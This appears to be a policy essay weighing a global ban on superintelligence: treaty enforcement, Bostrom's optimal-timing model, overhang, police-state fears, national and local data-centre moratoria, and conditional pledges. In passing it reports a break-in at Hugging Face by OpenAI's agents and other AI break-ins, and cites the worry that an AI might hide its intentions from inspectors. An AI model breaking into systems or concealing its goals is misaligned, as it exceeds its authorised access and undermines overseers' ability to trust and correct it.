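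Nobody dies when a government uses an off-switch, which makes it a more believable threat than an air strike but also one that a government might use too readily. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on AI, China or the United States could threaten to switch off the other's chips in a quarrel over Taiwan. Hackers who got control of the switch could do the same damage. Each country would have to trust its rival with a power over its economy that no existing arms treaty grants.

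### States that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped alone, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore denies AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-member states, while members can keep and make chips under supervision. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, though members could also cut off that access.

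The attack clause also applies to states that never signed the treaty and had no part in writing it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that it covers bombing a data centre that might one day produce something dangerous.

Members other than the United States and China would have little say either, because those two could agree to amend the treaty for everyone. India and France, which both have nuclear weapons and their own AI developers, might find that hard to accept. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear sites.

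A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. This requirement is meant to prevent the sudden exit that worried supporters of the mine treaty, but a state determined to build superintelligence could keep its chips and leave anyway. The other members would again have to decide whether to use force.

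### A treaty in stages

Because few governments would sign all this now, the draft includes a hypothetical path with six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital services, and early work on tracking chips. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test inspections, and the full treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

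Arms control has often grown in this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But nothing would restrict training until the fourth stage, and in the meantime algorithms would improve and more chips would be made. If the first three stages took five years and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 operations would by then permit models that would take 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train today. Governments would have to start with a much lower limit than the one in the draft, and locate many more chips.

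### Why supporters think it could work

Supporters reply that a ban needs only a few governments to cooperate. The two leading AI powers could agree first and use their control over chips, trade and security to bring in almost everyone else. Few companies can build frontier models, and the best chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Frontier AI development also currently leaves a larger physical trail than germ weapons, which a state can make in a vaccine factory.

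They also point out that inspections don't have to be perfect. A secret programme would have fewer chips, fewer researchers and no customers to pay for it, and it would have to avoid detection by spies, satellites and its own staff for years. If that made it slow enough, the others would have time to find it. This reply is strong for programmes that need tens of thousands of chips, but it gets weaker each year as better algorithms reduce the number needed. That is why the research ban matters so much, although it is the part of the draft that inspectors would find hardest to check.

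The strongest reply to the enforcement problem is that governments might want the ban to work. Scher and colleagues imagine the treaty in a world where leaders have come to believe that superintelligence would probably kill their own people too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat and would want its rivals' inspectors to be competent. Its scientists would also be more willing to report a secret project. This is the stag hunt again, in which each side keeps the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so.

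But the fear would have to last for decades and survive changes of government in every state able to build the technology. Scher and colleagues do not claim it would. They expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project succeeding despite the treaty against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

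## What would a worldwide ban cost if it worked?

Some opponents would object to a ban on superintelligence even if every country joined and nobody cheated. They argue that it would withhold cures from people who need them, give a world authority frightening powers, stall safety research, and lead to a dangerous leap in AI when the ban ended.

Most of these objections took their present form in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a week-long debate on pausing AI. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. Barnett (2023) warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary ban might never end. In February 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed case about lost benefits. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread fear of superintelligent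 AI.

### Lives that superintelligence might save

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette.

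In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and people who faced that rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

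Governments could also wait while researchers made the technology safer, though people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting another month is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying that month and missing a successful launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 8 months when it starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%.

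He then adds three cumulative refinements. People may care less about distant years than near ones, life after superintelligence may be twice as good, and each extra year may matter less to someone who already has many.

| Best wait before launch | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
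| Discounting the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| And extra years matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system close to superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause there for some months or a few years before full release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on training would stop developers from reaching the stage where he thinks a pause is most useful.

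The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year, whatever their age. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he starts from. The real rate is about 0.75%, and it will rise slowly as the people alive today grow older. At 0.9%, a reasonable figure for a decade from now, his formula gives a best delay of nearly 10 years, instead of 8 months, in the first case.

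### Whose lives count?

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. In 2003 he gave that loss so much weight that, as Barnett recalls, he concluded a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point.

Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reworked its model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, that would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

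In the same discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted the discussion, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what this moral view implied as one part of a more complex position, not claiming it was correct. He added that governments spend far more on the living than on people who might exist one day.

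Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the disclaimers in Bostrom's paper are not enough, because readers in power may take it as advice to hurry. He is particularly worried about Amodei reading it. He wants a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, summarised the paper within days in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), and noted Bostrom's view that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky.

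Bostrom also assumes that everyone would get the treatments. If only the rich got them, the average gain would be much smaller, but everyone would still bear the risk.

A ban on superintelligence would not stop all medical progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, leaves medical AI legal, so the world would lose only the further progress that superintelligence would add. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. But a critic in the discussion pointed out that he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

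The lost benefits count most heavily against a permanent ban, but only if researchers could eventually make superintelligence safe. They count much less against a moratorium during which the risk is falling. In Nick Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is 99% and research cannot reduce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the risk is about that high today, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

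### Would a temporary ban end?

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the American pause on funding gain-of-function research, and a partial halt to consumer genetic screening in 2013. The second includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he thinks led to the 1963 treaty, and the bans on human cloning and embryo editing.

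The cases do not divide this neatly. The 1958 moratorium had collapsed by 1961, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Gain-of-function research has since moved towards the second group, because the American funding ban of 2026 is permanent.

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a long AI ban, which he defined as legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might pass such a ban deliberately, or extend a short one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which grew into a plan to close all its reactors. The last one shut in 2023. Regulators can also make a legal technology too expensive to build, which is roughly what happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

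He expects an AI moratorium to be extended by default if companies must prove that their systems are safe before it can end. He doubts that anyone could supply such proof within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, soon agreed on precautions that let them resume their research.

Bostrom thinks an international ban would be especially likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. The officials in charge might also keep postponing the end of the ban. If they were always fairly young and healthy, each new group could reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades.

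Supporters can reply that a ban should continue if nobody can show that superintelligence is safe. That is a good answer only if officials would accept strong evidence rather than demand certainty. A treaty could instead expire unless its members voted to renew it. This would make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also make it easier for one impatient government to end the ban too soon.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

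Belrose and Barnett both argue that a long ban would need an intrusive world authority. Belrose later added a note to her essay clarifying that she has two separate objections. She thinks governments are unlikely to achieve a global pause, and that if they did, the power needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Barnett first argues that a country could gain by breaking the ban. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens because a small country can profit by undercutting the rest, and a country that built advanced AI alone might gain far more. Cheating would also become cheaper over time. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, the same trend would bring the price back down in 7 to 10 years. Algorithms in computer vision were improving even faster, halving the computing needed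 for a given result about every nine months.

If both trends continued, with computing prices halving every two and a half years, the cost of training a given model would fall by a factor of about 165,000 in a decade. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $600, so the authorities would have to watch ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. Barnett quotes an imagined example from Bostrom's earlier work, in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones that officers can monitor.

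Readers replied that the trends would not continue under a ban. Chipmakers pay for new designs by selling huge numbers of chips, so a tenfold rise in price would remove much of the money for making chips cheaper. One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments already control nuclear material, chemical weapons and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and argued that large data centres are no harder to control.

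The nuclear comparison works well for a ban's early years, when inspectors could watch a limited number of large sites. But a bomb will always need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good its design, whereas no similar minimum is known for the computing needed to train a dangerous AI. Barnett notes that the human brain runs on 12 watts, which suggests that the minimum could eventually be very low.

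So the need for mass surveillance depends on how long the ban lasts and how well it slows research. Governments could also let the ban end before they began searching homes. Another reader of Barnett's essay expected this, because people and states would almost certainly prefer ending a pause to living under totalitarian rule. If that's right, the greater danger is that the ban collapses.

Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell far short. He pointed to GPT-4, which seemed to understand human morality and treated its users kindly. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes such behaviour look less dependable, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is close. Barnett has since moved further from the idea of a pause, and in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

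Allowing superintelligence could also concentrate power. Several readers of Bostrom's paper feared that a few people might build an AI that obeyed only them and use it to rule everyone else permanently. Whoever controlled a ban's inspectors could abuse that power, but they would have less of it than the owner of such an AI.

### Would safety research stall?

Belrose argued that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time. They need to test it and fix what goes wrong, and AI researchers can do this only with models that exist. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker systems.

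Belrose thought the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 had already shown how safety research would fare under a ban. Researchers worried about advanced AI had nothing like a general system to study then, so they relied on theory and small experiments. She considered most of their results useless and some misleading. She also thought that safety and capability were almost inseparable, since the methods that turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants also made them more useful.

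But the years before 2020 are a poor guide to a ban that began now, because researchers would keep today's models, which are much more capable than GPT-4. Researchers could also investigate the real failures from the incidents of 2026.

How much research could continue would depend on the ban's wording. The draft treaty's cap on further training would let researchers train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 billion more tokens of text, enough for many experiments in changing the model's behaviour. The initial pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, read literally, would rule out much of this work.

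The deeper disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models would apply to a superintelligence. Belrose expected each generation of AI to be only slightly stronger than the last, so researchers could use well-tested systems to help make the next one safe. On that view, a ban stops useful learning once researchers have solved the problems they can find in current models. Yudkowsky expects that if the first AI powerful enough to take over is unsafe, researchers will not get a second attempt. If so, years of work on weaker models may not be enough, but building stronger ones to learn more would bring that system closer.

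Bostrom claims that safety research would move fastest once developers had the nearly finished system. This is plausible, but he assumes the speed of that research without measurements. Such a system would also be dangerous to keep, since someone might steal it or release it early.

### The jump when a ban ends

Overhang builds up because a ban can stop people from training larger models without stopping everything that makes training cheaper. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs. Chipmakers keep improving their products, so each dollar buys more computing every year. Researchers also find better algorithms, so each operation achieves more. Nobody can use these gains to train a stronger model until the ban ends, and then a company can use all of them at once.

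Belrose assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow fourfold in five years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, they would improve 243-fold in those five years. By this rough calculation, a company with the same budget could then train a model that would have required 972 times as much computing as its budget bought when the ban began.

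| What the ban stops for five years | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 4 times | 243 times | 972 times |
| Large training runs and chip improvements | None | 243 times | 243 times |
| Both of these and most research | None | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

The last row is for a ban in which limits on research cut the improvement in algorithms to 20% a year. The first two rows probably overstate the jump, because researchers would find fewer improvements if they could not run large experiments. None of the rows includes extra chips companies might buy during the ban.

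After a pause, AI would become no more advanced than it would have been without one, but developers would get there in one large step instead of many small ones. They would have no chance to find problems in intermediate models, and society would have no time to adjust. Belrose believed almost all the risk of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals came from sudden jumps like this.

She predicted in 2023 that any realistic pause would leave out hardware, because people use the same chips for games and science. The more serious proposals since then, the draft treaty and Plan A, would both control AI chips. But the treaty would let supervised factories keep making them, so the total number could still grow. Limits on chips prevent the hardware part of the jump only if they restrict both the total number of chips and their quality, and they don't prevent the part that comes from better algorithms.

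Governments could also lift the ban gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of training runs every six months, developers would take about five years to use up a 972-fold overhang. This would work only while the inspectors had authority, so the danger is greatest if the ban collapses. Belrose doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule. Barnett feared the opposite mistake, that governments would see how large the jump would be and keep extending the ban, which would make the jump even larger.

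### Muddling along

Another contributor to the 2023 debate thought both sides exaggerated how dramatic a world without advanced AI would be. Regulation made nuclear plants so expensive that no American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Someone who learned this in 1978 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state, but the rest of the economy kept growing. On this view, life would also slowly improve through other technologies during a long halt to AI, and no government would need extraordinary powers.

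The essay also lists technologies that people have held back with ordinary laws, professional norms and public disapproval. Scientists have done little research on deliberately cooling the climate, for example, although few laws forbid it. The essay argues that a ban lasts because each generation persuades the next to keep it, and that a police state would find this no easier than a democracy.

The nuclear power example suggests that a society can manage without a technology, but not that a ban on AI would last. Nuclear power was easier to give up because power companies could burn coal and gas instead, and no country expected a new reactor to let it dominate the others. The historical cases also cover only about 50 years, so they offer some support for a ban of that length but very little for one meant to last centuries. Over that time, chips and algorithms might improve so much that ordinary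 regulation could no longer control them.

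## Do partial bans add up to a full one?

Few supporters of a worldwide ban expect every government to adopt one at the same time. Some country, state or company would have to act first, and its example would affect both the chances of a wider ban and the speed of AI development in the meantime. Others might follow, or the first limits might use up public support and leave AI development to those who would never agree to stop.

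### Starting with one country

The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty but thinks one country could begin alone. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* claims that a ban in the United States, "and even just in California", would be enough to pause the most advanced models, because China and the rest of the world seem far behind. A government that saw uncontrollable AI as a danger would also treat foreign development as a security problem and press other countries to stop.

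An American ban would work as well as a full one for about a year, which is how long China is currently estimated to need to catch up. A Californian ban would probably work for less time, since the largest AI data centre is in Tennessee and companies could move their staff to another state.

PauseAI is more cautious in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, where it expects politicians to compromise and admits that a national pause might be worse than none, because it could let worse actors build advanced AI first. To reduce that risk, it proposes a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. The two positions are compatible only if the treaty is in place before the followers catch up.

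In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use their control over chips to stop anyone else from building it. This would go further than a national ban but fall short of a universal treaty. The British bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September would require the government to champion an international agreement, and more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. But Britain would give up much less than the United States, so British support is little evidence of whether the leading AI powers would follow.

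### From spray cans to a treaty

National bans have led to a binding international one before. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and Sweden, Norway and Canada did the same within a few years. Manufacturers switched to pumps and cheaper gases, which showed that people could give up this use of CFCs at little cost.

These countries then asked for a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community had capped its capacity to produce CFCs, so it asked for a worldwide cap. Each side wanted a treaty that required what it had already done, and the convention they signed in 1985 contained no limits. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and foam, kept growing.

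The American ban had a more useful effect on industry. By 1986 American producers feared further controls at home that their foreign competitors would escape, and that September their main lobby group backed international limits. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later. The national bans were only part of the cause, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes.

Like the CFC producers, American AI companies might prefer a treaty to a ban that applied only to them. But they could also lobby for repeal, which would be quicker and would let them resume work. CFC producers also had replacements to sell, while a company forbidden to build superintelligence may have nothing as valuable to offer. Nine years passed between the American ban on CFC sprays and the CFC treaty, and China would need far less time than that to catch up if American AI development stopped.

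Even a halt that no other country joins can help negotiators test inspections. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, and the United States refused to do the same. During the halt, Soviet scientists let a private American group install earthquake sensors near their main test site. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, but the next year the two governments let each other's scientists measure an explosion on site. A country that paused AI training could similarly let foreign experts try out methods for checking chips. It could also bargain by offering to extend the pause if its rivals joined, which it couldn't do if the ban were already permanent.

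National bans might also add up to a full one without a treaty. PauseAI points out that about 60 countries have fully or partly banned human cloning and that there is no verified case of a cloned person. France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against cloning babies in 2001, but the United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research. That demand blocked the narrower ban, which almost every government supported, and in 2005 the UN settled for a non-binding declaration. Few people want to clone a baby, though, so national laws could work against cloning and still fail against AI.

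### Leicht's case against a moratorium

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks partial measures would make AI more dangerous. He wrote *Press Play To Continue* in response to the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the week before. He argues that even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose the moratorium.

He starts from the view that AI is developing under unusually favourable conditions. Progress depends on huge data centres, so it is fairly gradual and governments can see who is building what. Several private companies compete for customers, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this industry, development might resume without any of these advantages.

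Leicht also doubts that a pause can pass. Its support comes from the left and right edges of American politics, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and moderates can show that they are not against technology by attacking the moratorium. He notes that Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it within hours, using terms like "idiocy" and "China First".

Even if the coalition won, he expects it would pass the wrong law. Many of its members care most about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and more people are motivated by these concerns than by the risk of human extinction. In negotiations, safety campaigners could lose the export ban or the limits on what companies do internally. Politicians facing an election would then claim the domestic law as a victory and promise to deal with the treaty later.

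Leicht thinks that would be worse than no pause, because chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say. Even one country that refused to join could become a haven for AI development, and he thinks the United States lacks the influence to get every country to join.

Campaigners often reply that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht accepts that this can work in climate policy, where any cut in emissions helps. But he sees no moderates offering a gentler version of the pause, and a weakened pause could backfire. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent audits, then pass narrow laws to fix the problems auditors find.

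A supporter of a pause replied to Leicht on the forum LessWrong in *contra leicht on ai pauses*, arguing that a pause would buy time to make AI safer and that it matters little who leads a race that probably ends in extinction. The supporter also asked what Leicht would do if audits showed that only a worldwide pause could reduce the danger enough.

The post objects that Leicht's scenario requires safety campaigners to be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. It argues that a demand as large as a halt would probably pass only if politicians believed that AI might replace humanity, and they would then want a treaty. The author also expects the American security establishment to resist a one-country pause, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one.

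Leicht replied that this forecast was too specific, because security officials would have to be powerful enough to delay a popular law for months or years while diplomats worked on a treaty, yet unable or unwilling to stop it altogether. He added that a halt would hit investors hard, and that developers might look for ways to build advanced AI without large, visible data centres.

Later events partly support each side. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start a domestic pause before any treaty existed, which is the order Leicht predicted. But the bill would stop training as well as deployment and is explicitly about the danger of losing control, so safety concerns have shaped it more than he expected. Those concerns might have less influence once the sponsors have to bargain for votes.

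Moderates have also offered milder measures, but none of these is a milder pause. In July Warner introduced a bill that would make data centres disclose their energy and water use and would tie tax benefits to efficiency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. They also report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is expanding the proposed FRONTIER Act to include audit and disclosure rules for AI that helps build new models. These steps resemble Leicht's programme. Calls for a ban may have made them easier to propose, but the summer's AI break-ins may also have helped.

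### What voters objected to

Leicht's doubts about the coalition fit the polling on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a national survey of 1,952 registered voters, paid for by OpenAI and taken just before the midterms. In it, 23% said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, and 15% said it was harm from AI.

OpenAI has a stake in the answer, but an independent survey gave a similar figure for AI. Researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views of data centres in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities.

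These figures may understate how much dislike of AI contributes to opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters oppose having a data centre in their community. Dislike of AI could make people more willing to believe warnings about power bills, even if they mention only the bills when asked why they object.

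Opposition also weakens with distance. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state. The same voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, when asked about the country as a whole. People who want a data centre built somewhere else have little reason to support a national moratorium, and even less to support a treaty against superintelligence.

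The local votes in November showed a similar pattern. The side favouring restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres, but only 51% in votes on planning rules that did not mention data centres. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, 28% said their vote was affected by feeling that politicians weren't listening, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. Some of these voters may lose interest in a wider law once their town can refuse a project.

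### After the local victories

Local limits have spread quickly. Campaigners counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans passed or proposed in California between June and October, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, even though the state had just passed its own disclosure laws. Legislatures also became less eager to attract the industry. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that the share of data-centre bills that introduced or increased incentives fell from about 32% to 11%.

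Aton (2026) reported in August, in *Coming to a county near you*, that governors and state lawmakers were wary of following New York's statewide pause. But Texas, Pennsylvania and Oregon also took action over the summer, and in October Virginia senator Russet Perry published a draft bill for a three-year data center moratorium. Her case for it is about electricity bills and power lines (Potomac Local, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill*, 2026).

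So far the limits have delayed very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared more than 300 local moratoria with the records of planned projects and found that these and New York's pause would probably delay three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expects American data centres to have in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Many moratoria don't cancel existing permits, and some expire before a developer needs approval. Michigan's 45 moratoria affect almost no planned capacity. The estimate could change, because it leaves out a Texas halt on environmental permits.

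A limit that does little can still satisfy the public, which makes it harder to campaign for a stronger one. If it visibly fails, opponents can use it as evidence against all bans. American alcohol laws show that partial bans can lead to a full one, but also that a failed ban can discredit the idea. Towns, counties and states went dry over several decades, and drink shipped in from elsewhere became an argument for a national ban, which began in 1920. National prohibition failed so visibly that the country repealed it in 1933, and no serious campaign has revived it.

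Congress may deal with the complaints about data centres without slowing AI. On 9 November, six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would overhaul federal permitting and make data centres pay for the transmission upgrades they need (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). It could remove a common reason for opposing data centres while making some infrastructure quicker to build. The bill's sponsors introduced it in September, so it was not a response to the local votes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 usually needed to bring a bill to a vote.

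Opponents have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. An early House proposal from Trahan and a Republican colleague would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Colorado replaced its main AI law with a weaker version while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

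None of these efforts had produced a federal law by the end of November, and Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are weaker than its own. Some Republicans want to protect local control over data centres. WKAR's *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions* (2026) describes a bill to do this from a Michigan Republican in a close race. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to overrule local opposition to data centres, although they have done so for housing. But local control also protects towns that want data centres, so it could make a national ban harder to pass.

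No country has banned frontier AI, so there is little evidence about how foreign governments would react to the first one that did. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, European privacy regulators formed a joint task force and several opened investigations, but no other EU country blocked it.

### Promises that depend on others

A government that fears stopping alone could promise to stop only if its rivals did. In the two-country game described earlier, suppose each country can sign a pledge that takes effect only when both have signed. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, each gets 4 if both sign and keep the pledge. If either refuses to sign, both race and get 2.5. As long as both would obey the pledge once it took effect, signing cannot leave a country worse off, whether or not its rival signs.

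The pledge removes the fear of stopping alone, but at that level of risk, a country would still gain by racing in secret after both had signed. The pledge would therefore need inspections and penalties.

Conditional promises often fail because the condition is never met. The European Union offered to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 30% by 2020, instead of 20%, if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It judged that they had not, and its target stayed at 20%. Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival does the same has a similar weakness. Such a promise would be more credible if an independent body could confirm that the condition had been met and a law then made the stop automatic.

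Even a clear and automatic promise may never take effect. Since 2007, American states with more than 200 electoral votes between them have agreed to back whoever wins the national popular vote for president. The agreement takes effect only when its members have the 270 electoral votes needed for a majority, which they don't yet have.

### Who would have to join?

A treaty can include the same kind of condition through a minimum-participation clause, which delays its obligations until enough states have ratified it. The clause protects the first members, but it also gives bargaining power to any state whose ratification is essential. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not take effect until industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out in 2001, that threshold could not be reached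 without Russia. Russia ratified the treaty in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

An AI treaty could take effect without the states that matter most if its threshold for doing so used the wrong measure. Estimates of China's computing power go up to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million in 2026. China therefore probably has less than a fifth of the world's total, so a treaty that required its members to hold 80% of that total could take effect without China.

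The clause would be more convincing if it named the United States, China and any other country with developers close to the frontier. But each of them could then block the treaty or demand concessions for joining. The ban would become harder to enforce during the wait, which a deadline would limit.

### Pressure on those outside

Members could also penalise countries that stay out. The American data-centre bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to any country without comparable laws protecting humanity, workers and the environment from AI. A commenter on the LessWrong reply cited this clause as a sign that the bill already dealt with export controls. Leicht doesn't think the clause is enough, because supply chains can move over time and many chips are already abroad.

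The clause would protect those who had already accepted a ban by making it harder for the halted construction to move abroad, as the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol did for its members. But few countries have the kind of laws it requires. American chipmakers would lose most of their foreign customers just as new construction stopped at home, and they would lobby hard for exemptions. The threat would be easier to believe if most buyers and toolmaking countries had already joined, but the first country to act would need the threat most when it had the fewest partners.

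Days after the midterms, Trump said he might penalise American companies that built data centres overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. He supports the industry, but such penalties would also discourage companies from building abroad to avoid any later American ban.

Members could instead offer outsiders something in return for restraint. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that most American allies did without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered much less. The article uses this to argue against an AI treaty, but allies might likewise give up superintelligence if a coalition's leading members could protect them from anyone who built it. Countries that had stopped their own development would find that hard to promise unless they could detect a forbidden project and halt it before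 it succeeded.
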